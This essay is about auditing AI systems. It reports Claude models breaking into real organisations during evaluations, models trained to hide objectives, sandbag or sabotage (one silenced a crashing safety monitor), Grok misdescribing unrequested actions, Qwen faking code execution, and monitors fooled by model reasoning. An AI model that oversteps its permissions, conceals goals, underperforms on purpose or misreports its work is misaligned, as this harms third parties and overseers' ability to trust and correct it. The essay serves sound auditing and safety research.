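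When auditors can run the model themselves, they can try to produce rare violations instead of waiting for them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) poses the problem of building a sampler that generates transcripts the original model could plausibly have written, but in which an unwanted behaviour appears much more often. Such transcripts can help auditors learn what violations look like and which situations lead to them. Simply counting the violations among them would greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use.

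### Anthropic's search for break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, across three incidents, the models had broken into real organisations' systems.

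In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and got into a database of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used stolen login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
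- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have worked. Anthropic's usual checks had also missed the incidents. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

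A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would probably have missed all six affected runs too. Each affected run would have had a 92.9% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all six is about 0.929^6, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of including at least one. (The general formula gives 35% because it allows an auditor to draw the same run twice.) For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have had to pick about 55,000 runs.

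Finding one run would also not have revealed the rest. Four of the six belonged to the same incident, so a sample of 10,000 would have included a run from each of the three incidents only about once in 800 tries.

The auditor would then still have had to notice the break-in. Each affected run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent more than 1,800 actions attacking its permitted target before it turned to the real company, so an auditor who read only the first half would have seen a normal test.

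Anthropic found the three incidents the day after it started looking. But in its haste, it relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which it had asked to investigate the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read somebody's personal information.

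Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first screen flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

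A random sample of 10,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of the seven runs. A wider list of records is less likely to leave out a violation, but random sampling from it can be close to useless for finding one. Screening is the only realistic way to search a list like this.

The wider search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence about its detection rate. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it ran the search. Reading a random 10,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts wouldn't help much either. Even if all of them were clean, the upper limit of 0.03% on the violation rate would allow for about 140,000 violations. Planting a variety of realistic break-ins among the transcripts would be a better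 test.

Anthropic also tested whether its regular two-stage monitoring of internal AI use would have caught the first three incidents. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, and flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. An auditor should therefore probably screen transcripts both with and without the reasoning and keep whatever the monitor flags in either version, even though this will produce more false positives.

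The result also depends on what counted as an incident. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several less serious kinds of behaviour. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. The September report had ruled out only other cases of similar or worse severity, so the two reports are consistent, but a reader who remembered the September report as finding "no other incidents" would have been misled.

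### Records missing from the list

In July, even an auditor who read the transcripts of all 141,006 runs without error would have missed the January break-in, because the run in which it happened was not among them.

*ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for measuring how often AI systems misbehave in tests, notes that drawing more transcripts reduces uncertainty only about the cases the test was set up to produce. Applying the result to real users requires a separate argument that the test cases resemble real use. Kinds of situations that never came up in the test can't affect the measured rate.

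A small share of missing records can matter more than everything in the sample. In the monitoring example, 50,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions were missing from the log. Suppose the auditor reads a random 3,000 of the 950,000 logged sessions and finds no violations. The upper limit for the logged sessions is 0.1%, or 950 violations. But the auditor knows nothing about the 50,000 missing sessions, and in the worst case all of them contain violations. The upper limit for the whole company is therefore 50,950 violations, or 5.1%, and a larger sample of the log would hardly reduce it.

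Missing records may also be worse than average, because the same fault can remove both a safeguard and the evidence. The Next Web reported that on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the setting that turned off the biological weapons filters also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges. The raw transcripts still existed, but an auditor who sampled only the filters' logs would not have seen them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover these platforms. The company wrote in August that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

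Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales by starting from the delivery papers and checking for matching entries in the accounts, the reverse of how they test whether recorded sales happened. An auditor of AI can likewise start from the computing bills, as in the monitoring example, or from network traffic logs or testing partners' invoices, and look for the matching transcripts. If the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen items and finds a transcript for every one, up to 3% could still be missing, by the rule of three. It is better to match the two lists in full, which software can often do.

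The auditor also needs to know how the company made its list. The office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. These were good questions, because the fourth incident was outside the list.

Anthropic noticed the gap because it had to gather the transcripts again for somebody else. An auditor can look for such gaps deliberately by having two teams list the relevant records without seeing each other's work. Suppose the records are tests that had internet access. One team finds 90, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The first team found 72 of the second team's 80, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all such tests, there are about 100. The two lists together contain 98, so about two are probably still missing. This works only if the teams search in different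 ways. If both rely on the same AI agent or the same incomplete database, they will tend to miss the same tests, and the estimate will be too low.

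## Testing a model for hidden misconduct

An auditor who read every transcript a company kept could still miss violations that the model would commit in situations that haven't come up yet. For example, researchers have built a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. If nobody from Anthropic had ever used it, its transcripts would show nothing wrong. Asking the model about this behavior wouldn't help much, because its makers also trained it not to admit it.

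To find conduct like this, the auditor has to run the model and deliberately create the situations. This is hard because the auditor usually doesn't know what to look for and can't test every possible conversation.

### From a suspicion to a finding

The office agent's published rule forbids it to act beyond what the user authorised. To test whether it complies, the auditor first writes down hypotheses that a test could contradict. "The agent is careless" is too vague to test, so the auditor might write "When a deadline is close, the agent uses passwords that nobody gave it." Hypotheses can come from past incidents, users' complaints, the tasks that the developer rewarded in training, or odd replies in open-ended conversation.

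The auditor then writes 200 varied tasks, each in two versions that differ only in whether the work is due within the hour or next week. Suppose the agent uses a found password in 21 of the urgent tasks and 3 of the non-urgent ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and because only the deadline changed, the deadline probably caused it. The tasks need to vary because if all 21 cases had involved the same spreadsheet, the auditor might have found only a quirk of that spreadsheet.

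Next the auditor searches the training data, preferably with software that matches meaning as well as exact words. Practice sessions in which the agent borrowed a password, finished on time and got full marks would help explain the behaviour and suggest other situations to test. Finding no such sessions wouldn't clear the agent, since models often apply what they have learned to new situations.

With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of patterns called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. If a feature related to passwords or stealing is active while the agent is supposedly formatting a table, the auditor has a lead to investigate, but not yet evidence of a violation.

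Finally, the auditor should confirm the behaviour with a second method that is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. A second AI judge reading the same transcripts is a weak check, because both judges may misread them in the same way. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a more independent check. The auditor briefly trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, allowing only a small share of the adjustable parameters to change, typically 3% to 25%. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up quickly, while one that doesn't learns it slowly or not at all. The auditor needs to compare the result with that of a similar model believed to be clean, or of the same model trained on unrelated behaviours.

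Kane and colleagues tested the restricted training on five pairs of models in which only one of each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out risks when nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting tricks failed to tell the two models in each pair apart, but the restricted training succeeded for all five pairs. When they compared behaviours within a single model instead, it worked for four of the five. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour itself. Nobody has yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

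### The first auditing game

Much of this procedure comes from an experiment that Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret aim and asked teams to work out what it was. This set-up is now called an auditing game.

The aim involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training and so steer what it learns. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate whether or not it belongs there, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. They then taught a version of Claude to exploit these biases at the expense of what people actually wanted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

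- The model read invented documents describing the biases.
- Example answers and reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.
- Further training taught it to resist attempts to make it confess.

A model seeking high scores had a reason to keep that aim secret and deny it, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give terrible scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. In the replication, the model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as well as specific habits.

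Four teams investigated the original model. Three had access to its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an ordinary programming interface, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

Investigators could find the answer in several ways. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation, so the simulated user sometimes revealed the secret, in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to complete a text about why "the assistant" behaved strangely worked in 11.4%. Investigators could also use sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model was exploiting a bias. Searching the training data was also important, at least for the AI agents that were given the same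 puzzle in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agents solved it 13% of the time working alone and 42% when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Those rates may be too optimistic because Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agents.

Four teams are too few to establish how much access matters. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a 25% chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor should ask for first.

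The replication shows the risk of relying on any one method. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 with somewhat different concealment training, both ways of getting it to speak as someone else almost stopped working. A sparse autoencoder did contain a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and were unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone who didn't.

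### AuditBench

Testing auditing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, four with each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The four differ in their training. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. To make the models hide it, the researchers then trained half of each group only on answers that revealed nothing, and the other half on those answers plus confessions marked as bad. Before concealment training, the models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the models taught from conversations on about 9%. The second method worked better, cutting these rates to about 2%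 and 1%, as Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March summary of the work.

The investigator was an AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test, set that model's instructions and use one additional tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

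| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many prompts supplied by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
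| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the agent often didn't use the tool at all. For example, the agent never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The honesty tool often misled the agent, because models it was applied to admitted to misconduct they had never been trained in. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. After reading them, the agent explored less on its own and often tested ideas taken from them, such as whether the model had a self-preservation motive. In other runs the agent had good evidence but didn't work out what it meant. For example, it saw features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but kept asking generic questions about puzzles. So showing that a tool can reveal a behaviour to someone who already knows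 about it isn't good evidence that the tool helps an auditor.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models taught from documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on models taught from conversations with the stronger kind. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the first, easier group. On the second, harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group but lowered it by almost 4 points on the harder one.

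The averages also overstate how much an auditor can gain by repeating a weak method, because the chance of success depends on the behaviour. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, three runs would find the behaviour at least once 73% of the time. But with chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Repeating that audit would mostly find the concern for animals again. Changing the tool worked far better, as the agent found the bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper.

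AuditBench is lenient about false accusations, because every model has a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. An agent that accused every model of ten things would be useless in a real audit, where a company would have to investigate each accusation.

### Blind tests that include innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested for false accusations of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging, without retraining them.

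The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models, partly because their odd behavior looked suspicious. Flipping a coin for each model would have got half of them right on average. The team then had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But it sometimes improved an innocent model as well, and the team still got only two models right.

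This kind of training therefore works better as a remedy than as a test. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it this way and measure the result. The developer doesn't need to decide whether the model had been hiding anything, but an auditor who has to report a violation does.

Anthropic's own audit did better, though against saboteurs that didn't try to evade it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who normally helps run these audits before a release then had two hours to reach a verdict, and he judged all five models correctly.

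The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning individual transcripts for all of them, but left the evidence against the other two out of its overall summaries. Their average scores also looked no worse than those of the innocent models, which misbehaved in unrelated ways. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by making it return no warnings. A few transcripts like that hardly change an average over 2,100, but any one of them is a reason to delay a release. Auditors should therefore read the worst transcripts themselves, even when the summary is reassuring.

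### Automated audits with Petri

The automated auditor in that test was an internal version of Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will see the tool's results as neutral.

Petri uses three AI models: an auditor, a judge, and the target, which is the model being audited. The auditor receives a short scenario, for example that the target works at a company and comes across evidence of fraud. It then simulates the target's surroundings by writing the instructions and the users' messages, inventing tools, and making up the results when the target uses them. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Afterwards, the judge reads the transcript and scores it on traits such as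 deceiving the user, cooperating with harmful requests and taking drastic steps that nobody asked for.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in scenarios. The third version of Petri lets users change the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on called Dish can run the target with its real instructions and surrounding software. Petri also works with Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth. A broad search with Petri can turn up a suspected behaviour, and Bloom can then measure how often it occurs.

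The most recent broad comparison of companies' models is in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026). Two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every target, and three judge models from different companies scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and both rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for taking steps nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. Anthropic was comparing its own model with its competitors', which could bias the results, although using judges from other companies reduces that risk. The results are almost a year old, and current models may rank quite differently.

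A model's deception score depends on how many of the scenarios invite lying, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that the model lies in a tenth of its conversations. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. Even repeated runs of one scenario can be hard to compare. As *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out, the auditor by default invents a new setting for each run, so a change in the target's behavior may just reflect a different setting.

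The invented surroundings are often unconvincing too, and a target that recognises a test may behave differently. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often Petri's transcripts passed for real use when compared with real transcripts. The rate was 4.6% at first and 32.8% once the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly.

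Making a test more realistic can also hide misconduct. When Anthropic placed temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material, several models took fewer drastic steps. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked the temptation. Their better scores may not reflect better conduct, so an auditor should check that the model noticed the temptation before counting a scenario as passed.

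Training can improve the auditor models, but the obvious rewards make them worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang first rewarded an auditor for transcripts that looked concerning, and it learned to fabricate alarming findings. When they rewarded it for naming a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

Training worked when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, and half of the training targets were innocent. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it very rarely accused innocent targets. It mostly stopped pressing for confessions and instead ran controlled experiments, changing one detail at a time. The improvement carried over to AuditBench's models, so AuditBench's original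 success rates probably understate what a well-trained small model can do.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted. An auditor who is good at finding those may not be good at finding misconduct that arises by accident in ordinary training.

Planted behaviours could be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of extra training on one subject, which tends to leave a clear trace inside the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that emerged more gradually might be spread more thinly and harder to detect. Some models are also trained on invented documents that describe their own misconduct, which may be why getting them to continue a text is so effective at exposing it.

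The models that Taylor and colleagues trained could also be harder to find than a model that worked out for itself that it should hide an ability. Their models were trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that reached the decision itself might do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. On the other hand, a model with its own reasons to hide something might adapt when the auditor changed tactics, which a model that only responds to a password can't do.

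Some evidence comes from behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent found several in Claude Opus 4 before the model's release. Kane and colleagues tested their restricted training on two more. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes pretends to have run code. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen's score for faking code execution was 64% of its score with unrestricted training. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had never got Qwen to do. So at least one method works on both planted and natural behaviours. But other researchers had already discovered the Gemma and Qwen behaviours, so the test shows that the method can confirm natural misconduct but doesn't show that it would have found it.

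The objection is right about how far the results generalise, but without planted behaviours there would be no way to estimate an auditor's detection rate. If an auditor finds four natural problems in a model, nobody knows whether the model had four or forty. When the behaviours are planted, whoever planted them can count how many the auditor missed. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, for instance, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of some larger class, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's detection rate on that class would be wide, from about 35% to 93%.

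Even a rough estimate of an audit's detection rate helps in interpreting a clean report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour that would break the rules, and that the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit catches 87% of such behaviours, roughly the best result on AuditBench's easier models, a clean report lowers the chance to 1.4%. If it catches 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%.

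Nobody knows which planted models most resemble real ones, so an auditor should report a detection rate for each kind and rely on the lowest when the stakes are high. The test set also needs models with odd but harmless behaviour, or an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. The developer shouldn't choose the planted behaviours for its own audit, because it would benefit from choosing easy ones. A supervisor could instead keep a secret collection of test models and include a few in each auditor's work, much as Gujarat re-checked its auditors' readings. Building test models used to be a serious obstacle, as the one for the first auditing game took Anthropic several months. AuditBench's models and the software for making more are now public, but auditors may learn to recognise the published models, so a supervisor would have to keep making new ones.

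## Preventing good behaviour that lasts only as long as the audit

Auditees can learn to recognise an audit. A company that knows when an auditor is looking can follow the rules then and break them the rest of the time. An AI company could do this by:

- recognising the test, for example by applying stricter filters to the auditor's account than to customers' accounts
- timing its conduct, for example by putting extra staff on reviewing alerts in the month that the auditor always examines
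- preparing a special version, for example by giving the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells.

A model may also recognise a test without its developer's help, which is a separate problem. The best-documented cases of companies and local governments behaving well only during an audit come from older industries.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The first of these cars were from model year 2009, and the EPA didn't accuse the company until September 2015.

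Manufacturers had to test cars already in use, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Neither programme revealed a problem. Testing more cars in the same way wouldn't have helped, because Volkswagen's software would have recognised the test every time.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that hired them. They fitted the cars with portable equipment to measure their emissions and drove five set routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars also went through the official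 test at the state regulator's laboratory.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 40% of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not part of the laboratory tests |

The engineers didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

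High emissions on the road don't prove cheating, because hills make any engine work harder, as car C's results show. But the engineers ran their road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engine at the start of the official test. Car C, a BMW, also met the limit in most kinds of driving, so it was possible for a diesel car to do so. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and told regulators that a recall would fix it. The regulators kept investigating and found that the software was detecting the tests. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

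Road test results are harder to compare than laboratory results because traffic, weather and the driver all affect emissions. Car B, for example, met the limit when it cruised at a steady speed on flat highway. Regulators therefore have reason to keep the laboratory test, which puts every car through the same conditions, and add road tests to check whether its results hold on the road. The EU began to require road tests in 2017. ICCT reviewed tests of European diesel cars made before then and found suspicious emissions in at least 77% of the results, using its own threshold.

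### Pollution on unmonitored days

An auditee that knows the date of a test can behave well only on that date, without having to recognise the test. American counties must keep fine particles in the air below a federal limit or face stricter and more expensive rules. For decades, many monitors measured particles only every sixth day, because someone had to visit the site to collect a filter. The EPA published each year's dates in advance.

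*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The cycle suits this comparison because the monitored day keeps moving through the week and hardly anything else that affects pollution repeats every six days. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

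To test whether monitoring caused the gap, Zou looked at places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. There was no gap near sites that measured every day. Near 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure, mainly because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days. The gap was also largest when the incentive was strongest. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

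A gap of 7% can change the verdict on a county. Suppose the monitors show an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, just under the limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the air is 7% dirtier on the five unmonitored days, the true average is 14.5 × (1 + 5 × 1.07) / 6 ≈ 15.3, and the county should fail. (This assumes that the percentages from the satellite also hold at ground level.)

Zou suspects that local governments contributed to the gap, since factories don't usually see last month's readings and would struggle to coordinate. On monitored days, governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning urging people to drive less and save energy. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so most of the gap probably has other causes.

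The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution from 2014 to 2020 was 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured every third day. Its result for sites that measured every sixth day was inconclusive, whereas Zou had found a clear gap at those sites and no significant one at three-day sites. The two analyses used different years and different pollution estimates, so both could be right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The EPA's air office said its own analyses didn't support the inspector general's findings, but it didn't share those analyses.

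The EPA stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024. This should make gaming harder for factories, but state and local agencies still receive the dates, and Zou mostly suspects local governments. Anyone who sees a technician collect a filter can also work out the fixed cycle by counting forward from that day. Daily monitoring would leave no unmonitored days. According to an old EPA estimate that Zou cites, it costs $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would cost about $12 million more a year.

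Even a daily monitor is useful only if it stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether any of more than 1,300 air quality monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments forecast bad air, and found clusters of monitors that did in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. An auditor should therefore check when records are missing, as well as how many.

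### The breast implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with a cheap silicone gel that it hadn't declared to regulators. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the gel from inspectors, according to The Scientist's *Breast Implants Arrest Made*. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that in 1993 he allegedly gave the first orders to deceive the company's German certifier.

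The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits, so staff had time to hide the gel. Its audits were also poorly suited to detecting this kind of fraud. It certified PIP's quality management system, as EU law required, but never tested the implants, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*. The French regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected the factory in June 2001 and didn't return until March 2010. In between, it left routine inspections to TÜV Rheinland, which didn't send it the annual reports.

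The evidence that exposed PIP came from people the company didn't control. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* shows that health professionals filed 8 reports of problems with the implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote to the regulator repeatedly and got no reply. After these reports and a tip-off, AFSSAPS questioned the company, found some of its answers inconsistent and sent inspectors. Dawn reported that the inspectors noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall of the factory. French authorities later advised more than 30,000 women to have their implants removed.

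AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered the fraud, given how elaborate it was. AFSSAPS had an interest in reaching this conclusion, because it hadn't visited for almost nine years, and the containers by the wall suggest that the concealment was far from perfect. But it was right that surprise isn't always enough, and it recommended combining unannounced visits with a comparison of raw materials and finished products. Suppose a factory made 100,000 implants that each needed 300 grams of approved gel, but bought only 10 of the 30 tonnes required. At least two thirds of the gel in those implants must have come from somewhere else, even if no inspector ever finds it. If the company forged its invoices, inspectors could check them against the supplier's copies.

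In response to such weaknesses, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices:

- at least once every three years, at unpredictable times, and more often for high-risk devices
- with at least two auditors, for at least a day
- taking a recently made device, preferably straight from production, and checking it against the approved design.

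The manufacturer should pay for all this. Where auditors need a visa, it should also give them an undated invitation, so that the visa application doesn't reveal the visit in advance. In their regular audits, certifiers should compare the quantities of crucial raw materials with output.

The recommendation created no new legal duties. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*.

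One surprise visit every three years could be enough to catch a company that uses the wrong material every day, but it is unlikely to catch one that cheats only occasionally. If a company breaks the rules for one week a year, a randomly timed one-day visit has about a 2% chance of falling in that week.

### A simulation of repeated audits

Companies that face repeated audits can learn the auditor's habits. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. The figure could be the share of users' complaints that the company handled correctly. In some rounds, an auditor compares the reported figure with the true one and flags any gap larger than the margin of error.

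The simulated company uses one of five strategies:

- It reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- It adds 5 percentage points every time.
- It makes five estimates of the figure and reports the highest.
- When the true figure is low, it cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 5 points.
- It adds 5 points only in rounds when it expects no audit.

Cutting the sample can hide an exaggerated figure because it widens the margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a reported share p and a sample of n cases. For a reported figure of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100, so an exaggeration of 5 points exceeds the margin only in the larger sample.

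The table shows how many rounds passed on average before the auditor detected three of the strategies.

| Audit design | Adds 5 points every time | Cuts the sample and adds 5 points | Adds 5 points only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
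| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

The last design is slow to catch a constant exaggeration, but it halves misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with auditing every third round. The minimum sample catches a company that shrinks its evidence, but it would also flag an honest company with only a few cases to report.

None of these designs catches a company that exaggerates only between audits, because the company always knows the dates in advance. Even choosing the dates at random fails if the auditor then announces them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the four randomly chosen rounds secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 simulations. A company that exaggerated every time lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed which rounds would be audited and was honest in those lasted 2.1. To escape completely, it would have had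 to guess all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

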